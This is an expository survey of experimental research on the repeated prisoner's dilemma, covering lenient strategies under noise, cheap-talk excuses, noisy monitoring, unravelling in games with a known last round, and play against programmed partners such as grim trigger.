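| Grim trigger | 14 / 3.0 | 7 / 8.4 | 11 / 12.3 | 4 / 24.0 |
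| Lenient grim trigger (after two rounds) | 6 / 2.4 | 18 / 9.0 | 2 / 14.0 | 5 / 27.9 |
| Lenient grim trigger (after three rounds) | 6 / 1.8 | 28 / 9.0 | 24 / 14.7 | 11 / 29.2 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 5 / 1.5 | 0 / 8.7 | 17 / 14.7 | 20 / 29.7 |
| Tit-for-two-tats with two rounds of punishment | 0 / 1.9 | 11 / 8.9 | 11 / 14.7 | 12 / 29.6 |
| Tit-for-three-tats | 1 / 0.9 | 3 / 8.4 | 5 / 14.5 | 9 / 29.6 |
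| Always cooperate | 0 / −1.3 | 3 / 6.9 | 0 / 13.3 | 6 / 28.1 |

At the three higher ratios, 60 to 63 per cent of players used lenient strategies, including always cooperate, but only 18 per cent did at a ratio of 1.5. Most lenient players at a ratio of 2 used a version of grim trigger that tolerated two or three rounds of defection and then never cooperated again, but at a ratio of 4 most were also forgiving.

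Always defect was the most common strategy at a ratio of 1.5, and it earned the most. At a ratio of 4 it was again the most common single strategy, but it earned the least of the eleven, almost 9 points (about 29 cents) a match less than tit-for-two-tats. Actual earnings fit these calculations. The subjects whose choices best fitted always defect earned significantly more per round than the others at a ratio of 1.5, and significantly less at ratios of 2.5 and 4. Some of these defectors had hardly ever tried cooperating.

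Fudenberg and colleagues chose the payoffs at a ratio of 4 so that win-stay lose-shift would be an equilibrium. Evolutionary simulations with mistakes favour this strategy, but no subject appears to have used it. The researchers repeated the analysis on 100 random resamples of the subjects to check the precision of their estimates, and win-stay lose-shift never received a positive share. It would have earned 25.4 points at that ratio, well below the lenient strategies, so subjects were right to avoid it.

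Some of the apparent leniency could come from players forgiving at random, as in generous tit-for-tat, which the estimation method tends to classify as tit-for-three-tats. When Fudenberg and colleagues added randomizing strategies to the list, most of the leniency still seemed to come from strategies with a longer memory. Their analysis, which they describe as a first step, suggests that models based only on the last round, such as semi-grim, leave out more in noisy games than in games without errors.

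In 2016, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 18 experiments from two leading economics journals for *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, following analysis plans fixed in advance. An online record of replications lists their replication of the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues as successful, meaning the effect was significant and in the same direction as the original. This kind of test is good evidence for a difference between treatments, but it can't confirm the estimated shares of eleven strategies. Anna Dreber worked on both the original experiment and the replication project.

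Cooperation varies a lot between groups of subjects. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, repeated the game with a ratio of 2 and an error rate of 1/8 at the University of Nottingham. Only 47 per cent of subjects meant to cooperate in round 1, compared with 75 per cent in the last matches at Harvard. An estimated 44 per cent always defected, compared with 17 per cent at Harvard. Arechar and colleagues think that differences in the subjects or in match length explain the gap. The Nottingham subjects who cooperated were again mostly lenient or forgiving.

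### Why tit-for-two-tats paid

Suppose that 77 per cent of partners always mean to cooperate and the rest always mean to defect, which roughly matches the estimates for a ratio of 4. One move in eight goes wrong. If a partner cooperates in round 1 and defects in round 2, there is a 77 per cent chance that the defection was a mistake. If the partner defects again in round 3, the chance that both defections were mistakes falls to 32 per cent. A tit-for-two-tats player starts punishing after this second defection, whereas a grim trigger player would have stopped cooperating for good after the first, which was probably a mistake.

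Yet tit-for-two-tats isn't an equilibrium in any of the treatments, because a player who knows that the partner is using it can do better by defecting now and then. Suppose the benefit-to-cost ratio is 4 and the player has just cooperated. Cooperating costs 2 points, and intending to defect lowers the chance of actually cooperating from 7/8 to 1/8, so a deliberate defection saves 1.5 points on average. The partner retaliates only if the player's next move is also a defection. If the player means to cooperate next, the deliberate defection raises the chance of two defections in a row from 1/64 to 7/64. Retaliation costs the player 6 points on average, so the expected loss is 6 × 6/64, or a little over half a point.

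Defecting deliberately a second time in a row is a bad idea, because the chance of retaliation in the next round then rises from 1/8 to 7/8. The second defection loses about 4 points on average and again gains only 1.5. The best way to exploit tit-for-two-tats is therefore to alternate between defecting and cooperating, as Tester did in Axelrod's second tournament.

Almost nobody at Harvard used the alternating strategy, which was one of the 20 candidates and had an estimated share that never rose above 1 per cent. Someone who tried it would also have met grim trigger and tit-for-tat players, who punish a single defection. The most profitable strategies that Fudenberg and colleagues considered were less aggressive, defecting once at the start and then following a lenient strategy. At a ratio of 2, the best strategy that people used earned 5.3 per cent less than the best of these, but the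 gap was 0.9 per cent at a ratio of 2.5 and only 0.2 per cent at a ratio of 4. With so little to gain and only about eleven matches to learn from, people had little reason to discover these strategies.

Leniency can also be part of an equilibrium. At a ratio of 4, the version of lenient grim trigger that switches to permanent defection after two rounds of defection is an equilibrium if the error rate is between about 3 and 28 per cent. It isn't one without errors, because a player could then defect in the first round without being punished and cooperate from then on. When moves can go wrong, a single accident after that first defection can trigger permanent defection.

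### Paying back a defection

Fudenberg and colleagues found that some people played tit-for-tat even though it wasn't an equilibrium, and that cooperation rose most between ratios of 1.5 and 2, although tit-for-tat becomes risk-dominant only at 2.5. Bigoni and colleagues explain some of these results differently, arguing that many of the supposed tit-for-tat players were using a similar strategy, which they call Payback.

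A Payback player starts by cooperating. If only one player defects, that player owes the other a round, in which the debtor cooperates while the other defects. Then both go back to cooperating. Suppose Anna and Ben both play Payback with the standard payoffs, and Anna defects by mistake in round 3. In round 4 Ben defects and Anna cooperates, and from round 5 both cooperate. Each earns 14 points from round 3 to round 7. If both played tit-for-tat, the same mistake would leave Anna with 15 points and Ben with 10. If both Payback players defect by mistake in the same round, neither owes anything and both continue to cooperate.

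Payback is an equilibrium in all six Harvard treatments. This contradicts Fudenberg and colleagues, who had stated that always defecting was the only equilibrium at a ratio of 1.5. The margin is narrow. According to formulas that Bigoni and colleagues derived, a player whose partner uses Payback expects 6.47 points from following the strategy and 6.42 from defecting in round 1 and following it afterwards.

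They also calculated the belief threshold for each ratio, which varies with the cooperative strategy that partners use:

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Threshold with tit-for-tat | Threshold with grim trigger | Threshold with Payback | Observed cooperation in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Cooperating never pays | Cooperating never pays | 0.81 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 79% |
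| 4 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 76% |

The threshold for Payback falls below one half between ratios of 1.5 and 2, where cooperation rises most. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that risk dominance predicts cooperation in noisy games after all. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only four games and they chose Payback after seeing the results. At a ratio of 2, tit-for-tat misses the cut-off by just 0.02. Tit-for-tat's threshold also falls more between 1.5 and 2 than between any other neighbouring pair of ratios, so using the size of the threshold instead of the cut-off would have predicted the same jump in cooperation.

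They then estimated the strategy shares again with Payback on the list:

| Ratio and error rate | Tit-for-tat, original estimate | Tit-for-tat, with Payback on the list | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1/8 | 19% | 14% | 8% |
| 2, 1/8 | 6% | 0% | 7% |
| 2.5, 1/8 | 9% | 4% | 11% |
| 4, 1/8 | 7% | 0% | 15% |
| 4, 1/16 | 4% | 0% | 12% |
| 4, 0 | 14% | 0% | 17% |

Tit-for-tat disappears in four of the six treatments, but this result depends on which other strategies are considered. When the list includes only always cooperate, always defect, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and Payback, tit-for-tat has a share of 14 to 31 per cent and Payback has 13 to 31 per cent. When Bigoni and colleagues removed either Payback or tit-for-tat from this list, the remaining strategies fitted the choices about equally well. These data therefore can't show which of the two most people were using.

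The Nottingham experiment independently supports the idea. Arechar and colleagues included apologetic tit-for-tat, a strategy in which players who have defected by accident accept one round of retaliation without hitting back. In the treatments without messages, its estimated share was 19 per cent at a ratio of 1.5 and 33 per cent at a ratio of 2, while ordinary tit-for-tat dropped out of the analysis. Unlike Payback players, apologetic tit-for-tat players make amends only for accidents, not for deliberate defections. To separate Payback from tit-for-tat directly, researchers could look at players who defected against a cooperator and then cooperated while the partner retaliated. In the next round, a Payback player would cooperate again, while a tit-for-tat player would defect. But a tit-for-two-tats player would also cooperate, so this comparison alone wouldn't identify Payback.

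In *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (2022), Juan Li and colleagues proposed a strategy that takes a longer history into account. A cumulative reciprocator counts how many more times the partner has defected than they have themselves, and cooperates as long as the difference stays within a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of one, they overlook a first defection, as a tit-for-two-tats player does. But a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating soon exceeds this tolerance. In their experiment, cumulative reciprocity predicted people's choices better than several classical strategies did.

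### Visible intentions and cheap excuses

If people are lenient because they can't tell a mistake from a deliberate defection, they should become less lenient once they can. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested this by showing players both their partner's intended move and the actual move. They used benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.5 and 4 and kept the error rate at 1/8.

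Cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors. More than two thirds of subjects used strategies that depended only on intentions. But the additional cooperators weren't lenient, since they mostly used simple strategies that depended on at most the previous round and punished a first intended defection. This is good evidence that much of the leniency in the original experiment came from uncertainty about intentions.

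A minority still took outcomes into account, and how they did so depended on the payoffs. At a ratio of 1.5, about 15 per cent of subjects treated anything other than successful, intended cooperation as a defection, so they punished accidents too. At a ratio of 4, about 19 per cent retaliated only when the partner had both meant to defect and succeeded, and did not punish an attempted defection that accidentally came out as cooperation.

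Outside the laboratory, people usually have to take their partner's word for what they intended. Arechar and colleagues therefore had players send one of two messages with each move, saying which action they had chosen. The partner saw the message together with the actual move. Because nothing stopped players from lying, a self-interested player had no obvious reason to believe the messages. The table shows how often people meant to cooperate:

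| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Round 1, no messages | Round 1, with messages | All rounds, no messages | All rounds, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 39% | 28% | 25% | 21% |
| 2 | 47% | 60% | 33% | 44% |

Messages significantly increased cooperation at a ratio of 2. They seem to have reduced it at a ratio of 1.5, but neither decrease was significant at the 5 per cent level.

Messages honestly reported the intended move in 78 per cent of cases at a ratio of 2 and 68 per cent at a ratio of 1.5. Cooperators, who had no reason to lie, raised these figures. Players who meant to defect admitted it only about 60 per cent of the time. When a player's move came out as a defection but the message claimed that the player had meant to cooperate, the claim was true in only 24 per cent of cases at a ratio of 2 and 8 per cent at a ratio of 1.5.

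Players still gave these excuses some weight, at least the first time. At a ratio of 2, when a partner cooperated and said so in one round, then defected in the next but claimed to have meant to cooperate, 52 per cent of players responded by cooperating and saying so. When the partner admitted the defection, 29 per cent did. After two defections in a row with the same excuse, only 16 per cent did. Consistent with this, the most common cooperative strategy estimated in both games was a version of tit-for-two-tats in which players punish an admitted defection at once but wait for a second one if the partner claims the first was an accident.

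Believing excuses lowered a player's earnings when many partners were dishonest. At a ratio of 1.5, players who always defected while claiming to cooperate earned 0.39 points a round, more than players using any other strategy. Players who always defected and admitted it earned only 0.26, yet they were twice as common as the dishonest defectors, perhaps because many people dislike lying. At a ratio of 2, subjects who usually opened by cooperating and saying so earned 0.95 points a round, compared with 0.85 for everyone else, so trusting others no longer put them at a disadvantage.

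### What players can observe

In the experiments above, noise changed the players' moves. Experimenters can instead give players unreliable information about those moves. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), by Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette, compares games in which players saw each other's moves exactly, both saw the same noisy signals, or each saw a noisy signal that the other couldn't see. Subjects cooperated in all three, but they used more complex and more lenient strategies when the signals were noisy. Players were therefore more lenient whether the error was in the move or in the information about it.

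Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, studied what happens when players can sometimes be certain that a partner defected. At the University of Konstanz, pairs saw a public signal of each player's move, and each signal was wrong 20 per cent of the time. In one treatment the two signals were independent. In the other, they were independent only if the players' moves differed. If the players made the same move, the signals always matched, even when they were wrong. A cooperator who saw two different signals in this treatment could therefore be certain that the partner had defected.

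Bao and colleagues predicted more cooperation in the second treatment, where the signals were linked. Two players can then sustain cooperation by defecting permanently as soon as the signals differ. With g = ℓ = 0.8, this is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.54. With independent signals, grim trigger requires a δ of at least 0.81, slightly above the 0.8 used in the experiment.

In the first five rounds of the last three matches, subjects cooperated at almost the same rate in both treatments, 78 per cent of the time with linked signals and 79 per cent with independent ones. Linked signals prevented false accusations, but they also deprived defectors of the benefit of the doubt, so subjects were less lenient. When players had cooperated and only the partner's signal showed a defection, 79 per cent cooperated again with independent signals, but only 33 per cent did with linked signals. Cooperation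 also fell faster over the five rounds with linked signals, by 19 percentage points compared with 9.

Many subjects used the information sensibly. With linked signals, 71 per cent cooperated again when both signals showed a defection, which made sense because two cooperators can easily see this result. An estimated 56 per cent followed strategies that depended on whether the signals matched, mostly the permanent punishment just described. But they seem to have missed a less obvious implication. If a cooperator's own signal wrongly showed defection while the partner's showed cooperation, the mismatch also proved that the partner had defected, yet 83 per cent cooperated anyway, although this estimate is very imprecise (standard error 22 points).

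In the treatment with independent signals, Bao and colleagues classified 76 per cent of subjects as unconditional cooperators, a far higher share than in other experiments. Subjects could chat freely for two minutes before each match, and nearly all used the time to agree on what to do. Bao and colleagues suggest that talking made people care more about their partners. The estimate also covers only the first five rounds of three matches, so some of these cooperators might have punished a partner whose signals stayed bad for longer.

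## Games with a known last round

In most of the experiments described so far, a match could always continue for another round, so anyone who defected risked losing future cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, neither can later punish a defection in that round. Fixed-length matches therefore help show whether people reciprocate only because they expect something in return.

### Why defection should spread back from the last round

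A player using a threshold strategy cooperates before a chosen round m as long as nobody has defected, and defects from round m onwards whatever happens. Always defect is a threshold strategy with m = 1. In a ten-round match, a player with m = 11 never defects first.

With the payoffs scaled as before, Anna's earnings depend on when she starts to defect:

| Anna starts to defect | Her total for the match |
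|---|---|
| One round after Ben | m − 1 − ℓ |
| In the same round as Ben | m − 1 |
| One round before Ben | m − 1 + g |
| Two rounds before Ben | m − 2 + g |

Each player does best by defecting one round before the other. If both follow this logic, they defect from round 1.

Economists call this reasoning backward induction, and it doesn't work when the game ends at random. Anna only has to want more money to defect in round 10, but to defect in round 9 she also has to believe that Ben will defect in round 10 whatever she does. Each earlier round requires a further belief about what the other player believes.

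### A small chance of meeting a reciprocator

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a little doubt about the partner is enough to break this chain of reasoning. In their main model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the partner can only play tit-for-tat. A self-interested partner then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because the first unprovoked defection would reveal that the partner is self-interested, and both players would defect for the rest of the match. While many rounds remain, the loss from mutual defection outweighs the gain from a single defection.

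A two-round match shows the calculation. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, used payoffs of 800 for mutual cooperation, 350 for mutual defection, 1,000 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for the victim. Suppose a partner is a conditional cooperator with probability r, and that self-interested partners cooperate in round 1 but defect in round 2. A self-interested player who does the same expects

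800 + 1,000r + 350(1 − r)

Defecting in both rounds earns 1,000 + 350 = 1,350. Cooperating first is at least as good if r is 200/650 (about 31 per cent) or more.

In a three-round match, self-interested players can have reason to cooperate if the chance that a partner is a genuine conditional cooperator is about 13.5 per cent. Suppose self-interested players cooperate in round 1 with a probability of 35 per cent. About 44 per cent of all partners then cooperate in round 1, and 31 per cent of those are conditional cooperators, which is just enough to make cooperation worthwhile in round 2. In round 1, a self-interested player expects about 1,334 points from either move, so has no reason to change that probability. The required chance keeps falling as matches get longer, because some self-interested players defect early, and a partner who is still cooperating is therefore more likely to be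 a conditional cooperator.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the match, though they acknowledge that the limit is generous. With the standard payoffs and a 10 per cent chance of a tit-for-tat partner, their formula guarantees cooperation only before roughly the last 60 rounds, so you have to work out the equilibrium of a ten-round match directly.

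They also showed that players can cooperate even if neither is a reciprocator or believes that the other is one. Anna and Ben may each know that the other is self-interested, but if Anna isn't sure that Ben knows this about her, she can still gain by pretending to be a reciprocator. In a second model, each player thinks the other might simply enjoy mutual cooperation. The players may then cooperate until near the end, but they may also defect throughout.

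### Testing the reputation theory

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether such beliefs matter by varying the chance of meeting a reciprocator. Every subject made 200 choices. In three conditions, subjects played 20 matches of ten rounds, and the chance that their partner was a computer program playing tit-for-tat was zero, 0.1 per cent or 50 per cent. In the fourth, subjects met a new partner every round, so they couldn't build a reputation.

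Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel's *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) gives the fullest available account of the results. Subjects cooperated most when they had a 50 per cent chance of meeting a program and least when partners changed every round. By the end of the sessions, more than 60 per cent cooperated in round 1 of the ten-round matches, but fewer than 10 per cent did in round 10. A 0.1 per cent chance of meeting the program made no significant difference, which isn't surprising if subjects already thought that some people reciprocate.

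Cooperation never disappeared among subjects who changed partners every round, even after 200 rounds. Andreoni and Miller call the willingness to cooperate that people bring with them to the laboratory "homemade altruism".

Cooper and colleagues examined individual behaviour and found much less support for the theory. They had 40 people play 20 one-round games with different partners, and another 30 play ten one-round games for practice and then two ten-round matches. Cooperation was 22 per cent in the last ten one-round games, compared with 52 and 57 per cent in the two long matches. But almost a quarter of the subjects cooperated in the last round, which self-interested players in the theory never do. Cooperation also stayed above 50 per cent until round 9, whereas the version of the theory they tested implied that it would fall below 10 per cent by round 5.

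Only 3 of the 30 pairs behaved exactly as the theory requires. This is a harsh test, since a pair failed if even one of its 20 choices was unexpected, or if a genuine reciprocator cooperated in round 10. When the test allowed for last-round cooperation, about 30 per cent of pairs passed. The subjects also had only two matches to learn in.

In a later experiment by Cox and others, as described by Embrey and colleagues, players who moved first in each round saw how their partner had behaved in an earlier game. This should have removed much of the uncertainty that makes a false reputation worth building, but cooperation increased. Cox and others suggest that people guess when their partner is likely to stop cooperating and plan around that, without working out what the partner expects of them.

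### Cooperation can rise and unravel at once

Early experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether people learn to defect sooner. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had subjects play 25 ten-round matches, and reported in 1986 that the average round in which subjects intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 in match 13 to 7.4 in match 25. In two of Andreoni and Miller's conditions, however, the first defection came later with experience, on average before round 2 at first and after round 5 by the end.

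Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five experiments with 340 subjects. In the sessions where Andreoni and Miller's subjects always played other people, first-round cooperation rose from 36 per cent in the first match to 86 per cent in the last, while last-round cooperation fell from 14 per cent to zero. An experiment by Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth showed the same pattern: cooperation rose from 61 to 93 per cent in round 1 and fell from 22 to 7 per cent in round 10. In matches of two or four rounds, average cooperation fell with experience.

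They then ran their own experiment at New York University, in which each subject played 20 or 30 matches of one game. For a match of H rounds, the belief threshold for choosing grim trigger over always defect is

p* = ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

This measure leaves out the option of defecting near the end, so it shows how risky it is to start cooperating but doesn't identify an equilibrium. The table gives cooperation rates for matches 1 to 15 and for matches 16 to 30.

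| Rounds | g | ℓ | p* | Round 1 | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 29%, then 20% | 4%, then 3% | 15%, then 9% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.83 | 0.41 | 49%, then 57% | 8%, then 4% | 35%, then 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.41 | 49%, then 45% | 10%, then 4% | 28%, then 21% |
| 8 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.19 | 80%, then 88% | 9%, then 3% | 60%, then 55% |

Embrey and colleagues gave the two middle games the same threshold but different lengths. If people cooperate in long matches because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds, the eight-round game should produce more first-round cooperation. The rates didn't differ significantly, which suggests that length matters mainly because it makes cooperation more valuable. But there were only three sessions of each game, and the rates differed by 12 percentage points in later matches, so some doubt remains.

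In the game most favourable to cooperation, cooperation rose in round 1 but fell overall as subjects gained experience. Two kinds of learning explain this. At first, many subjects switch back and forth between cooperation and defection, and some of their early defections come from confusion or experimentation. Over time they settle on threshold strategies and stop defecting in the early rounds. They also learn that partners defect near the end, so they try to defect first.

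Suppose a subject always plans to defect from round 5 but follows this plan in only 60 per cent of early matches. Once the subject stops making mistakes, the average first defection comes later, even though the plan has not changed. A researcher who looks only at this average could conclude that the subject has learned to cooperate for longer.

The share of play that fitted a threshold strategy perfectly rose from 52 per cent in the first match to 79 per cent in the last in the five older experiments, and from 60 to 85 per cent in the new one. It rose in every experiment where the change could be measured. The rise is less informative in the four-round games, because people who always defect also fit a threshold strategy. Pairs in the most favourable game who both cooperated in round 1 provide better evidence of unravelling. The round in which their cooperation most often broke down moved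 earlier by about one round for every ten matches.

Cooperation unravels slowly, partly because people don't reason very far back from the last round. In an experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee, described by Embrey and colleagues, teams of two discussed each move. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents, but didn't consider that their opponents might be planning the same thing. Cooperation still unravelled faster among teams than among individuals.

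The payoffs also affect how quickly cooperation declines. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated 1,000 matches. In the game most favourable to cooperation, first-round cooperation was still above 80 per cent at the end, although cooperation had fallen to about 20 per cent in round 4 and 9 per cent in round 5. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. When they gave the simulated players from the most favourable game the harsher payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 per cent within 50 matches, so differences between the groups of subjects weren't the main reason the games' results differed.

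Evolutionary simulations can produce a similar delay. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) found that defectors eventually eliminate cooperation, though it sometimes flourishes for a long time first. He attributed cooperation's greater success in Axelrod's best-known simulation to the limited set of strategies, which changed the game's equilibria.

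Some theorists question backward induction. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) describes an alternative in which a player who becomes less willing to follow grim trigger in the last round also becomes less willing to follow it in every earlier round. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium if H − 1 ≥ 2g. This condition holds in all of Embrey and colleagues' games except the four-round one with harsh payoffs, where first-round cooperation was lowest. But the approach rules out cooperating early while planning to defect at the end, which is what most experienced subjects do.

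### Four hundred matches in twenty days

A laboratory session is too short to show whether unravelling ever stops. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment on 20 consecutive weekdays (*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2017). Each day, people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk played 20 ten-round matches with randomly chosen partners. Of the 113 who started, 94 completed the experiment, playing about 375 matches each. The payoffs made g and ℓ both 1, which gives a very low belief threshold of 0.11.

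For about a week, the first defection came earlier each day. After day 7, the daily changes were no longer statistically significant. Cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 still declined during each day, but it rose overnight by 17 and 14 percentage points, respectively, a recovery that a single-session experiment would have missed.

Mao and colleagues call 36 of the 94 players resilient cooperators because, in at least 80 per cent of their matches during the stable period, they cooperated until their partner defected. Most of the other 58 started in the same way but defected from round 10, 9, 8 or 7. From day 2 onwards, the resilient cooperators earned significantly less than the others. Yet total cooperation stayed above 84 per cent throughout the experiment.

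Resilient cooperators slow unravelling because defecting early against them forfeits points. Suppose 40 per cent of players are resilient cooperators, who never defect first, and everyone else defects from round 7. A player who defects from round 6 earns 7 points against either type. A player who waits until round 10 earns 11 points against a resilient cooperator and 5 against anyone else, for an average of 7.4. Waiting therefore earns more than defecting from round 6, but it would earn only 5 points if there were no resilient cooperators.

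In simulations by Mao and colleagues, cooperation unravelled back to round 1 without resilient cooperators. When resilient cooperators made up 40 per cent of the population, most of the other players settled on defecting from round 8, 9 or 10, and cooperation remained stable for 4,000 matches. The smallest share that prevented complete unravelling was about 10 per cent.

These simulations assume that resilient cooperators never change, so they can't show that real ones would last that long. The evidence that they would is the two weeks of stable behaviour. Embrey and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing the most cooperative subjects from their simulations sped up unravelling only a little. Differences in how the experiments were set up may partly explain the disagreement. Mao and colleagues split their players into two groups of fewer than 60, so each person probably met every possible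 partner about seven times, without knowing who they were. Some players may have cooperated to keep the whole group cooperative, a motive that is much weaker in a session of 30 matches.

Experience with continuous-time play can also help sustain cooperation. In an experiment, Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea found that cooperation rose sharply when players could change their move at any moment, because partners could respond to a defection almost immediately. In *Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Cheng and Zhao (2025) found that people who first played this way cooperated more when they later played round by round. Playing round by round first didn't reduce later cooperation in continuous time.

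### What a planned betrayal says about motives

In a match with a random end, someone who cooperates to protect future earnings can make the same moves as someone who thinks it wrong to betray a cooperator, but a known last round separates the two. In Embrey and colleagues' game most favourable to cooperation, 88 per cent of experienced subjects cooperated in round 1 and 3 per cent in round 8. Most of those who opened with cooperation evidently didn't feel obliged to repay their partner's cooperation once they had nothing more to gain.

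People might also defect in the last round because they expect their partner to, rather than because cooperating can no longer bring future benefits. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments designed to separate these explanations. Both found that cooperation was mainly strategic.

Last-round cooperation understates how many people would have cooperated to the end if their partners had too. A conditional cooperator whose partner defects in round 7 also defects in round 8. If 40 per cent of players never defect first and everyone else defects before the last round, only 16 per cent of matches (0.4 × 0.4) are still cooperative in the last round. By the same calculation, if about one player in six was willing to cooperate throughout, the last-round rate would be about 3 per cent.

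Even steady cooperation until the last round isn't always unselfish. When Mao and colleagues asked players to explain their strategies, some who had kept cooperating mentioned their partner's welfare, fairness or guilt about defecting first. Others said that cooperation was profitable in such a long experiment, and some said only that they cooperated with anyone who cooperated with them.

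## Play against opponents that follow a fixed rule

Players' claims that they reciprocate are hard to test when the partner is another person, because the partner may be learning, guessing or changing plans. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using a programmed partner. If one group faces tit-for-tat and another faces a partner that always cooperates, any systematic difference between the groups comes from how people react to the two rules. Rossetti and Hilbe note that researchers can also use computerised opponents to study reactions to strategies that interest theorists, even if few people would play them.

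The researcher can also work out the best reply to a fixed rule in advance. If the subject knows that the partner will reciprocate, and the match is likely to continue, defecting no longer makes sense as a precaution and loses the subject money.

The drawback is that people may treat a program differently from a person. Few people feel guilty about exploiting a program, and trying to teach it a lesson has little point. Experimenters can hide that the partner is a program, but then subjects have to guess what kind of partner they face. Hiding it can also involve deception. Roth and Murnighan told their 1983 subjects that they were playing different individuals, but the experimenter made all the other side's moves.

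People play differently depending on what they are told about their partner. In one repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment, people played either a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots drew more cooperation than the humans did, but this advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing a bot. People remained biased against bots even as the bots kept cooperating.

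### Tit-for-tat and unconditional partners

Psychologists were programming partners in the 1960s and 1970s, before most economists took up the method. They often compared three rules: tit-for-tat, always cooperate and always defect. With the standard payoffs, a subject who makes the same move for ten rounds earns:

| Partner's rule | Subject always cooperates | Subject always defects |
|---|---|---|
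| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 |
| Always defect | 0 | 10 |

Only tit-for-tat gives a self-interested subject a reason to cooperate. Someone who wants to repay kindness should also cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, so comparing play against the two opponents helps to separate self-interest from the wish to repay kindness.

Michael Kuhlman and Alfred Marshello found both motives in a 1975 experiment. They first sorted participants by how they preferred to divide points with another person. Those who wanted the largest joint total cooperated with both tit-for-tat and the unconditional cooperator. Those who wanted the most points for themselves cooperated mainly with tit-for-tat, and those who wanted more points than the other person defected against all three rules. Averaging across the groups would make people look moderately reciprocal, which isn't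 a good description of any group.

Subjects in such experiments usually had to discover the partner's rule by playing. Some persistent defection could therefore come from people who never cooperated, and so never learned that a tit-for-tat partner would have cooperated in return.

### A partner known to play grim trigger

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed this uncertainty by telling subjects they would play a computer that followed grim trigger, and explaining what that meant. Subjects had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting. In every round, the screen showed the computer's move for that round before subjects chose their own.

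Each player earned 75 points for mutual cooperation and 30 for mutual defection. A player who defected on a cooperator got 120, and the cooperator got 15. These payoffs make g equal to 1 and ℓ equal to one third, so cooperating throughout is better when the continuation probability (δ) is above 0.5, and defecting throughout is better below that. When the match ends at random, switching from cooperation to defection partway through is never optimal.

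Mistakes would have been harder to identify if the computer had played tit-for-tat instead of grim trigger. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat only when δ is at least 0.75. A player who has defected against tit-for-tat may have good reason to cooperate again, whereas doing so against grim trigger always loses points.

Duffy and colleagues recruited 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, in 2020 and 149 American workers on Mechanical Turk. They ran further sessions with 101 Irvine students in 2025, using mostly higher values of δ. Everyone played 24 matches, four at each of six values of δ. The table shows the expected points for a whole match and how many people cooperated in round 1:

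| δ | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting | Students, 2020 | Online workers | Students, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83 | 123 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 125 | 140 | Over half | Over half | Nearly half |
| 0.7 | 250 | 190 | 76% | 74% | Not used |
| 0.85 | 500 | 290 | Not used | Not used | 78% |

At the highest δ each group faced, subjects defected on between 22 and 26 per cent of opening moves. These subjects had no reason to doubt that the partner would reciprocate. At δ = 0.85, opening with defection reduced their expected score by at least 210 points, or 42 per cent of what they could have earned.

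Doubt about the partner seems to matter in ordinary experiments. Using estimates from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, Duffy and colleagues calculate that experienced players with human partners would cooperate in round 1 about 16 per cent of the time at δ = 0.1 and 63 per cent at δ = 0.7. Students who faced the computer responded more strongly to δ, cooperating 10 per cent of the time at the lower value and 76 per cent at the higher. Knowing the partner's rule brought people closer to the best reply, but a substantial minority of their moves were still wrong.

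Risk aversion is an unlikely explanation. Subjects would have to be far more risk-averse than people usually are in experiments for defection to be attractive even at δ = 0.67, the lowest value at which cooperation paid. It also can't explain why about half the subjects cooperated at δ = 0.4, where defecting was better. In the 2025 sessions, a paid test of risk attitudes didn't help predict behaviour.

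Only one of the 100 students in 2020 and one of the 149 online workers defected in every round of every match, while two students and eight online workers always cooperated. In the eight matches where cooperation was profitable, subjects defected in every round only about one time in eight. About half of those who defected in the first round of such a match cooperated later, when it could no longer help them.

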